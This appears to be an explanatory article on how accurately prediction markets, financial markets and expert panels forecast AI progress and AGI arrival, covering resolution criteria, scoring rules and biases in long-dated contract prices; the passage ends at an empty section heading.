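# How accurately prediction markets, financial markets and experts forecast AI progress

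## What is being forecast, who forecasts it, and what "efficient" means

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given date. They come from exchanges where people bet on the outcome, websites that average volunteers' guesses, and panels of specialists. Share and bond prices also reflect forecasts, though less directly, because investors who expected AI to transform the economy would pay different prices from those who did not. The event that draws the most attention is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work.

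Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In late October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was 8 November 2030. To count, a single program must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to tell it from a human. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives this century. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), the panel's AGI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group of specialists known for the scenario *AI 2027*, are among the earliest.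 In November 2026 its members, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

Timing explains some of that gap. The panel answered in April and May. The AI Futures Project revised its dates after 5 November, when METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the project named METR's estimate as its biggest single source. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

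### One name for several events

AGI has several definitions, and the choice among them can move a forecast date by more than the choice of forecaster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires businesses to use the machines as well as engineers to build them, but that may not explain all of the 69-year gap. Even when the definition is fixed, according to the review, the framing of the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" system, with an easier set of tests. Its median in October 2026 was September 2027, three years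 earlier than the median for the stricter question.

Other questions are less directly about the technology. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the trading app Solflare, reproduces a contract from the exchange Kalshi that pays out if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. In April 2026 the contract's price implied a 44% chance. That is a forecast of a company announcement, which OpenAI could have commercial or legal reasons to make early, late or never. Economists and people concerned with catastrophic risk often care instead about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic growth or human survival at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AI system could pass all of Metaculus's tests years before it had such an effect.

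Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee objects that nobody will know how to score it. The objection has some force because the report does score its predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and a prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them to count as right.

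Better definitions would not make everyone agree, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The opening figures also support this. Metaculus's criteria are stricter in one respect, because they include a robotics threshold while the expert panel's exclude physical work, yet the Metaculus date is about twenty years earlier.

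### The forecasters and their rewards

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade with real money for profit. Sports account for more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026). The AI contracts that attract money tend to settle soon. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October 2026. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reports that bets on one OpenAI model release came to nearly $10 million, and describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they know from work. Such bets leak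 company information, but they also make the price a better forecast.

Manifold runs on play money called mana. Users can buy mana but cannot cash it out, though they could donate it to charity when AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* described the site in January 2024. Winning mostly earns them standing among other users. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and stood at about 2036 in April 2026. That figure is a mean, which a thin tail of very late dates pulls above the median, so it is not comparable with the Metaculus median without an adjustment.

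Metaculus is a forecasting platform that collects and averages probabilities without any trading. It scores its users and keeps their records, and AI Impacts notes that the published "community prediction" gives some users more weight than others. The site prints a range beside each median, and an earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that the range marks the quartiles. In October 2026 the range for the first general AI system ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so the crowd put a quarter of its probability before the first date and a quarter after the second.

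Financial markets reward investors only for returns. A bond trader doesn't need a view on AGI, and a share's price reflects its buyers' beliefs about AI along with interest rates, competition and the quality of the management. But far more money is at stake than in prediction markets. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's possible value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, while the Polymarket contract on that value had attracted about $3 million. Banks and brokers also employ sell-side analysts to publish estimates of companies' revenue and earnings, usually for the next few years. Accuracy helps an analyst's career, but so do clients' goodwill and the trading business that the research brings in.

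Domain experts work on the subject itself, here AI research, AI policy or the economics of AI. Their employers pay them for that work, and they lose little if they answer a survey wrongly. Superforecasters are generalists with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, and their reputation depends on maintaining it. The two groups met in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophe. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, according to Hadshar's account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Judges can assess an argument immediately, but they can't award a prize for accuracy about the distant future until the outcome is known.

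### Reading a price and scoring a forecast

In the standard contract, a "yes" pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 60 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 50% sells, which pushes it down. The price stabilizes when buying and selling balance. People conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability, which is safest when the contract settles soon.

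A single outcome is little evidence of whether such probabilities are accurate. In August 2026 Angie Nixon won a Democratic Senate primary in Florida after Kalshi's price had given her about a 5% chance, but as HR NEWS points out, things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. A proper test checks many forecasts for calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 20% should happen about 20% of the time. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, tried this on 645 primary contests and found that in the competitive ones underdogs won roughly 30% more often than Kalshi's prices implied. If that 30% applied at every price, candidates priced at 20 cents would have won about 26% of their races. This is only one analysis, from an advocacy organisation, but it is the right kind of test.

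A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve "yes", for example, answering 30% to all of them gives perfect calibration. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and this failure to distinguish between questions. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

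The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. The other term, p(1 − p), depends on the question and can't be reduced by skill, so a Brier score means little on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, and that the useful comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

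### Efficient is not the same as accurate

A price is informationally efficient if nobody can expect to profit, after costs, by trading on available information. It is accurate if it is close to what happened. A price can have either quality without the other. A contract that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads should cost 50 cents. That price is efficient, but its Brier score is 0.25, which is poor on a scale where 0 is perfect. If a contract on an event with a true chance of 99% trades at 90 cents, anyone who knows the odds can expect to make money from it. The price is therefore inefficient, even though its expected Brier score is about 0.02.

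Efficiency can be harder to judge in forecasts about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median date for an AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. If the claim stands, a market price in line with the survey would have been badly wrong, but it would have been inefficient only if somebody in 2024 had grounds to know better. That is difficult to establish afterwards, because a lucky guess looks the same as an informed one.

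The definition also depends on what information counts as "available". A price may reflect everything public and still omit what a laboratory's staff know about an unreleased model. For AI this gap could be large, as the redactions in METR's study suggest.

The obvious way to test efficiency is to see whether anyone beats the market's prices. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a start-up founder who used AI tools, turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, or about 54,000 times the original stake. If every price had been fair, the chance of multiplying a stake that much, by any sequence of bets, would have been at most about one in 54,000. This is not convincing evidence against efficiency, because millions of people use these exchanges. If enough of them gambled as boldly, luck alone could produce a few such fortunes,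 and newspapers do not profile the people whose bets failed. For a convincing test, researchers would have to choose a strategy in advance and then track its results.

Every test of market efficiency also tests a model of what the right price would have been, so a failure does not show whether the market or the model is at fault. Finance economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. For a contract that settles next week, the model need only assume that the price should roughly equal the probability, and luck averages out over thousands of contracts. Shares and long-term bonds require a theory of how investors discount distant money and how much extra return they demand for bearing risk. Suppose an economist argues that investors who expected transformative AI would demand a higher real interest rate (the rate after expected inflation), finds that long-term real rates are low, and concludes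 that investors do not expect it. She may be right, but the low rate is also compatible with investors expecting it while her theory of interest rates is wrong, or with investors not having thought about the matter at all.

### Judging forecasts before they come due

None of these methods applies directly to AGI, because the main questions are still open. The Metaculus question on the first general AI system has a closing date in December 2199. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's basic weaknesses. The arrival of AGI would not help much, because most of the open questions would resolve on more or less the same event. Forecasters would get close to one observation, which would settle as little as it did in the Florida primary.

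The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Theory can be used to estimate how far the price of a long-dated contract should stray from the probability even when every trader is sensible. Long-range forecasts on other subjects show how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon, the time between a forecast and its settlement, grows. Markets and crowds have answered many shorter-term questions about AI, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, and those answers can be scored. Forecasts on open AGI questions can be checked for consistency, by seeing whether differently worded versions agree and whether the dates move sensibly after news. Bond yields, share prices and analysts' estimates suggest what investors with large sums at stake expect, subject to the joint-hypothesis problem. Specialists, superforecasters and the public have also answered identical questions, so their forecasts can be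 compared fairly. The least certain step in much of this is drawing conclusions about the long-term question from short-term ones. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI doubts that the two forecasts have to go together. Someone can predict every benchmark score correctly and still expect AGI to take decades if they think the benchmarks leave out what is hard.

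## Why the price of a long-dated contract can differ from the probability

Someone who buys a contract on AGI arriving by the end of 2035 pays now and may wait nine years for a payout. Because of that wait, the price she will pay depends on several things besides the probability of the event.

### Money that could earn interest elsewhere

Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 in nine years if an event happens, and a No contract pays $1 then if it does not. A trader believes the chance of the event is 30%. She is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain. The exchange pays no interest, but she could earn 4% a year in a bank. A dollar in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, to her today, because 70 cents in the bank would grow to a dollar by then. The Yes contract is worth 0.30 × 0.70 = 21 cents to her. The No contract, which she believes has a 70% chance of paying,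 is worth 0.70 × 0.70 = 49 cents.

Yes and No together cost about a dollar, since exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so when Yes costs 51 cents, No costs about 49. The trader buys Yes below 21 cents, buys No when Yes is above 51 cents, and does nothing in between. If everyone shared her belief, the price of Yes could stay at 25 cents or at 50.

If a trader thinks the event has probability q, and a dollar at settlement is worth D today, she stays out whenever the price lies between qD and 1 − (1 − q)D. That band is 1 − D wide whatever she believes, or 30 cents at nine years and 4 cents at one year. Even a trader who is certain that the event won't happen has no reason to bet against it in a nine-year contract until the price passes 30 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026) give a one-year example in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return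 in 2025, and for months No cost about 96 cents. That put Yes at about 4 cents, which could happen even if no trader thought the chance was 4%.

People with other beliefs will still trade inside this trader's band, but only if their beliefs are far from the price. At 36 cents, the middle of the band, only people who put the chance above 51% will buy Yes, and only those who put it below 9% will buy No. Everyone in between stays out, so the price doesn't reflect what they know.

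The middle of the band is also closer to 50 cents than the trader's belief is. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) recounts an explanation by Antweiler, who modelled the problem in 2012. If a contract worth 20 cents costs 18, a Yes buyer expects to make 11%. If it costs 22, a No buyer pays 78 cents for something worth 80 and expects to make less than 3%. Traders therefore correct an underpriced long shot sooner than an overpriced one.

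### Interest, early settlement and resale

The two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay a yield on open positions. In late 2026 Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on cash and on positions valued at the last traded price, to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket paid 4%, but only in eligible markets, which at launch were political and geopolitical, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*. Neither company guarantees its rate. Kalshi started at 4.05% in October 2024, and Polymarket pays from its own treasury and reserves the right to cap the total.

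If the 3.5% interest did last nine years, a trader who spent it on more of the same contract would increase her holding by 3.5% a year whatever the price did, so each contract would become 1.36 contracts by settlement. Her band would shrink to between 29 and 33 cents. This assumes she could earn a modest 4% elsewhere. Maresca takes 10% as the long-run average return on American shares, and a trader who compares the contract with shares has a wide band even with interest.

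| Terms, for a trader who believes 30% | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| No interest; money earns 4% elsewhere | 21 cents | 51 cents |
| The same, but Yes would pay after four and a half years | 25 cents | 51 cents |
| 3.5% interest; money earns 4% elsewhere | 29 cents | 33 cents |
| 3.5% interest; money earns 10% elsewhere | 17 cents | 60 cents |

In the second row, as is common for contracts with a deadline, Yes can pay as soon as AGI arrives, but No cannot pay until the deadline has passed. The chance of early payment makes Yes more attractive, which skews the band upwards.

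A trader doesn't have to hold a contract to the end, because she can sell it. If Yes costs 25 cents and she expects good news about AI to lift it to 30 within a year, she can make 20% without waiting until 2035. But she needs other traders to change their minds, and being right about AGI does not ensure that. Resale alone can't remove the band, because a price that follows the lower edge rises by 4% a year as the deadline approaches, which is the same return she would have earned at the bank.

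Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the discount on Polymarket. They took contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, with no large reversal later, and used the best-priced of them to infer what return traders demanded for waiting. Their estimates ranged from roughly 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Likely outcomes were more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. The true discount may be smaller, because leaving out reversals excluded favourites that collapsed, and long-dated favourites have more time to collapse.

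One adjustment divides the contract's price by D, the present value of a dollar paid at resolution. This works when the outcome is nearly certain, but it fails for mid-range prices. If a nine-year Yes contract costs 30 cents and No costs 70, dividing both by a D of 0.70 gives probabilities of 43% and 100%, which add up to more than 100%. No single correction works for an AGI contract at 30 cents, so a forecast based on it should give a range of probabilities.

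### Winnings that may be worth little

Suppose the trader who gives AGI a 30% chance also thinks it would kill everyone in a third of those cases. She can only spend her winnings if people survive, which she thinks is 90% likely. In those outcomes her chance of having won is 20 in 90, so Yes is worth at most 22 cents to her, even before the cost of waiting. A trader who thought AGI would always kill everyone would pay nothing for Yes, even if she were certain AGI was coming.

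Abundance has a similar effect. He and Treich (2012), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, include the case where the event itself changes how rich the traders are. They assume logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If traders have wealth w, gain Δ if the event happens, and hold an average belief of q, the price is

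wq / (w + Δ(1 − q)).

When traders' average belief is 30%, a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives costs 18 cents if AGI would double everyone's wealth, and 4 cents if it would multiply it by ten. The price is below 30 cents because traders value an extra dollar less when they are richer, not because they have misjudged the probability.

The same formula can also give a price above the probability. If AGI would halve the traders' wealth, the price is 46 cents, because a Yes contract then works as insurance. A programmer who expects to lose her job to AI might sensibly pay more than 30 cents for one. Such personal stakes cancel out if they average zero and are unrelated to beliefs, as He and Treich show, but AI investors who stand to gain probably also expect AGI sooner than most people do.

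How much this matters depends on the contract and the size of the bet. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI could pay out while people can still spend dollars and most still have jobs, so the winnings would be useful. Yes buyers could never collect on a contract on human extinction, so its price is almost useless as a forecast. Someone who bets $50 for fun may never think about her wealth after AGI, but someone considering a bet large enough to correct the price probably would.

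### Whose beliefs the price reflects

Even if a contract settled immediately and the winnings were useful, its price could differ from traders' average belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) models risk-neutral traders who each stake a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a Yes price of 30 cents, a dollar buys 3.33 Yes contracts or 1.43 No contracts. Each Yes contract must be paired with a No contract, so 30% of the money must be on Yes. The price therefore settles at 30 cents when traders with 30% of the money think the chance is above 30%.

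In Manski's model, a price of 30 cents means that 30% of traders put the event's probability above 30%, but it doesn't show how far above. If those traders are certain of the event and everyone else is just under 30%, the average belief is close to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. If they are barely above 30% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, the average is close to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. For a price of p dollars, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p². This range is widest at 50 cents, where the average could be anything from 25% to 75%.

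Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this was a worst case, because real people rarely stake everything on a small disagreement. If traders have logarithmic utility, they bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Other levels of risk aversion gave nearly the same price when beliefs were fairly similar. With beliefs spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average. They also compared betting prices on American football games with forecasts from a free contest, in which about 1,300 people per game estimated the teams' chances of winning. The prices were close to the contestants' average estimate.

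Wolfers and Zitzewitz's argument that prices are close to traders' average belief is more convincing for football than it would be for AGI, because it depends on beliefs being close together. They acknowledge that prices do worse when opinions are widely spread or the price is near $0 or $1. One of their own tests resembles the AGI case more closely. Respondents to a consumer survey gave, on average, a 31% chance that a share fund would rise by at least 10% in a year, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With beliefs this spread out, the simulated price depended significantly on how risk-averse the traders were. He and Treich later worked out when the price exactly equals the average belief. It does so for every spread of beliefs only if traders have logarithmic utility. For it to do so with every kind of risk-averse trader, beliefs must be symmetric around 50%, and beliefs about AGI arriving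 by a given year would be symmetric in that way only by chance.

Weighting traders' beliefs by their wealth is another difficulty. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest it may improve the forecast, since people who judge events accurately should grow richer over time. This is plausible in markets that settle every week. But nobody has yet collected on a correct bet about the arrival of AGI, so the richest traders in such a contract made their money some other way. If much of that money came from AI shares, the price could be higher than the average belief.

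*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied that a price is useful if it predicts well, whether or not it matches the average belief, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what people know. This is a good defence where prices have a track record. AGI contracts don't have one, so we have to rely more on the theory to interpret their prices.

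### Thin trading and publicity

The latest price is minutes old in a busy market but may be weeks old in a quiet one, where nobody may be willing to trade at it. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), on contracts about economic statistics, lists stale quotes, fees, wide gaps between buyers' and sellers' offers and small order sizes among the reasons that prices differ from beliefs. According to Maresca, Kalshi's headline figure is the price of the last trade, while Polymarket's is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If the last trade was at 38 cents and the best offers are now 20 and 40, Kalshi's method gives 38% and Polymarket's gives 30%.

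Low trading volume appears to reduce accuracy more in longer markets. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets that its author judged potentially useful. Among markets open for 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate, while shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. The author runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which competes with prediction markets, and heavily traded questions may be easier to forecast. Still, the finding fits the theory, since traders have more reason to avoid long contracts. The AI markets that Asterisk counted had drawn $25 million in total.

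Fees matter less than lost interest for AGI contracts. According to the data company Dune (2026), Polymarket introduced its first trading fees in January 2026, initially on some sports contracts and on cryptocurrency contracts that resolve quickly. A one-off fee of a cent or two would widen the band slightly, while nine years without interest costs 30 cents.

People also tend to overpay for long shots, and traders have less reason to correct the price when settlement is far away. Suppose a contract costs 3 cents but should cost 1. A trader who bets against it puts up 97 cents for an average gain of 2 cents, a return of about 2%. If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the bet is worthwhile only if the contract settles within about six months.

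The same calculation discourages traders from correcting a price that someone has moved for publicity. An AI company raising money, or a campaign for regulation, might want the news to report a high chance of AGI. If someone buys Yes up from 30 cents to 45 in a contract that settles next week, traders who still believe 30% can expect a quick profit from betting against it. In a nine-year contract that pays no interest, 45 cents is inside the band where they don't find it worth trading, so they leave the price there. Maresca cites Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who found that manipulation can affect prices for long periods and is easier in thinner markets. This doesn't mean that anyone has manipulated an AGI contract, but a sudden jump in a thinly traded one is weak evidence of new information.

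### The judge as well as the event

A contract pays out when a judge rules that the event has happened, so its price also depends on how the judge is likely to rule. Suppose the chance of AGI by the deadline is 30%, and the judge would recognise it in 80% of the cases where it had arrived and wrongly announce it in 5% of the cases where it had not. A Yes contract would then pay out with probability 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5%, which is close to the true chance because the two errors nearly cancel. If the true chance were 2%, false announcements would account for most of the price.

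Polymarket and Kalshi have different procedures for settling unclear outcomes. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody objects. Disputes can go to a vote run by UMA, an outside system for resolving them, and some contracts can end in a split payout. Kalshi amended its rules so that it decides a fair division of the money when missing data or another problem makes it impossible to determine the outcome. An even split raises the value of the less likely side. With a 10% chance of such a split, a contract that pays $1 on an event with a 2% chance is worth nearly 7 cents.

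Long-dated AI contracts are especially likely to become hard to settle, because the tests named in their rules may fall out of use. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions leak into the data used to train AI systems. Whoever settles a contract in 2035 may have to decide whether a score on an abandoned test still counts. Traders may therefore disagree about the price of such a contract even if they agree about the technology.

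### Proposed repairs

Kalshi and Polymarket have begun paying interest on positions to reduce the pricing error caused by long waits for settlement. Few long contracts have settled since then, so Maresca tested the effect of interest by simulation. In each of 400 sessions, ten AI traders built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bet on an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. Moving settlement from four days to two years raised the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 points he derived from Antweiler's model. Paying interest removed about 83% of the increase and had a larger effect on participation. With a two-year wait, the traders kept 17% of their wealth in the market without interest and 62% with it. Even with interest, the gap between buying and selling offers stayed wider than in the four-day markets.

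The error was probably small largely because each trader saw 200 random draws from the true probability, and so began with a good estimate of it. Nobody betting on AGI has similar information. Page and Clemen studied real trades and found biases of about 5 to 11 points when more than 100 days remained. But as Maresca points out, distant events are also harder to predict, and real data cannot easily separate that effect from the cost of waiting.

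Paying interest only in selected markets could even harm forecasts in the others. Gebele and Matthes observe that a trader can hold both Yes and No in an eligible Polymarket contract, collect 4% interest with little risk and contribute nothing to the forecast. The trader may then demand a higher return before trading a contract that isn't eligible. Gebele and Matthes did not find clear evidence of this effect in recent data.

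Exchanges can also tie up less of traders' money. Kalshi gives the example of a trader who buys No on two candidates for the same job for a total of $1.30. At most one candidate can get the job, so at least one of the contracts will pay $1, and the exchange requires only 30 cents up front. A question on the year AGI will arrive, with a separate contract for each year, could work the same way. Betting against several years would then tie up much less money, though betting on a single year would cost as much as before.

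A more ambitious idea is to denominate the contract in shares of an index fund. A trader stakes, say, 0.30 of a share to win a whole one, and her stake earns the market's return while she waits. This removes the cost of waiting for anyone who would otherwise have held the fund. It also removes the distortion from abundance, at least for a trader with logarithmic utility who keeps all her wealth in the fund. If AGI doubles share prices, her prize doubles in value but each dollar matters half as much to her, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for a risk-neutral trader, who values each dollar the same however rich she is. If she thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in time and expects it to double share prices, she'll pay up to 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 of a share, which overstates the probability. No choice of currency solves the problem of extinction, because the winners wouldn't be alive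 to collect.

A chain of short contracts is meant to avoid the long wait. The first contract settles after a year at the second's price at that time, the second settles a year later at the third's price, and so on until the last, which settles on the event. Each contract's price can be off by only about 4 cents on the dollar before someone can profit from correcting it, but the errors can all run in the same direction. If every price is as low as this allows, a belief of 30% again produces a first price of 0.30/1.04⁹, or 21 cents. The chain doesn't eliminate the cost of waiting, but it does guarantee a sale every year, which is valuable in a thin market.

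Forecasting platforms can score people against later forecasts, without requiring them to lock up money or wait until 2035. Someone who gives a probability today receives a Brier score next year, calculated with the crowd's new forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that news will move the crowd to 75%, and that the crowd will otherwise drift down to 15%. Her best answer is the weighted average, 30%, which is also her honest probability of the event if she thinks the later crowd will be well informed.

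Scoring forecasts against the crowd's later forecast rewards agreement. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% but expects the crowd to say 50% next year, for bad reasons, will score best by answering 50%. When everyone reasons like this, a mistaken consensus can last until the event disproves it. Scoring against a separate panel that hasn't seen the earlier forecasts would weaken this feedback, but it would not correct a mistake that the panel shares.

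## How accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

If the cost of waiting distorts long-dated prices, prices in settled markets should have been too close to 50 cents long before settlement, and the error should have shrunk as the date approached. Forecasts also get worse with distance because more can happen in the meantime. A forecaster who knows less about next year than about next week can stay calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities for next year, but her Brier score for those forecasts will still be worse. Studies of settled markets find both effects, though their long-dated prices usually come from only a few months before settlement.

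### Prices in the last months before settlement

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, offered contracts that paid according to each party's share of the vote in American presidential elections. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the market's prices with 964 polls from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. The price was closer to the result than the poll 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the vote, the market was significantly more accurate than the polls in every election.

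However, a poll measures how people would vote today, and early leads tend to shrink. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, adjusted the polls for this tendency and found that they then beat the market. Traders evidently discounted early poll leads, as a competent statistician would also do.

Page and Clemen's study of the now-closed exchange Intrade is a more direct test of whether prices work as probabilities. According to *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), they found that long shots were too expensive and favourites too cheap far from settlement. Near settlement, prices did not differ significantly from the rate at which events happened. Discounting predicts this pattern.

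A much larger study has since found a similar pattern. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le worked in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted the line

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds implied by the price).

Prices are calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. They are too close to 50 cents if b is above 1, and too extreme if it is below 1. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 when more than a month remained. The table applies Le's values of b for Kalshi to a Yes price of 30 cents and ignores a, which usually matters less.

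| Subject | Chance of the event, 12 to 24 hours before closing | Chance of the event, more than a month before closing |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 22% | 19% |
| Sports | 29% | 19% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30% | 24% |
| Weather | 32% | 24% |
| Finance | 30% | 27% |
| Entertainment | 32% | 31% |

In most subjects, a price of 30 cents more than a month before closing overstated the chance of the event. The cost of waiting for a payout can't explain the differences between subjects, because political prices were nearly as far off a day before closing, when waiting costs almost nothing, and entertainment prices were about right even at the longest horizon. Large political bets on Kalshi were also not made at more accurate prices than small ones. Trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract.

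The estimates are also less precise than one would expect from 353 million trades, because every trade in a contract shares the same outcome and one election can settle dozens of contracts. When Le allowed for this, about half the variation among the slopes was noise. The fitted pattern also poorly predicted the slopes of a subject left out of the fit. AI is not one of the subjects in the table, and Polymarket's contracts on technology launches fell into an "Other" group outside the comparison. AI therefore has no measured slope, and using one from politics or finance would be a guess.

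### Long shots at short horizons

Bets on long shots lose money on average even when settlement is close. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 12,403 events between 2021 and April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. Prices became more accurate as closing approached, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Traders don't need a large discount to wait ten days, so the delay before settlement is unlikely to explain the losses. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced them with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

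A 60% loss matters a lot to buyers but less to someone using the price as a forecast. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 60% on average before fees, the events happen 2% of the time, so the price overstates their probability by three percentage points.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found a smaller error in 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Buyers lost 19% of the money they spent on contracts priced below 10 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Those contracts paid out only 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

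Whether long shots lost or gained overall depends on how the contracts are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots lost 6% when each contract had equal weight, but gained 4% when related contracts were grouped by event and each event had equal weight. Long shots tended to do worse in events with many contracts, such as elections with a contract for each candidate. An AGI question with a separate contract for each year would be such an event. In Polymarket's "Tech" category, the closest to AI, long shots lost 21% with contracts weighted equally and 19% with all the money pooled, though the second estimate is compatible with no loss.

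Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's results also cast some doubt on the cost of tying up money as the main cause. Like Kalshi, Polymarket ties up less money when traders bet on some groups of mutually exclusive outcomes. Long shots in those groups lost no less than elsewhere, although a simple version of the theory predicts that they would lose less. The comparison is between different events, so tying up less money may still have some effect.

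The bias can change within a day. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found that long shots in contracts on daily maximum temperatures were overpriced mainly at the more distant horizons. In the last twelve hours, favourites were overpriced instead, by nearly ten times as much. A simple recalibration brought no statistically significant improvement, even with thousands of past contracts available, so there is little reason to expect a precise correction for AGI forecasts.

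### Markets against averaged opinions

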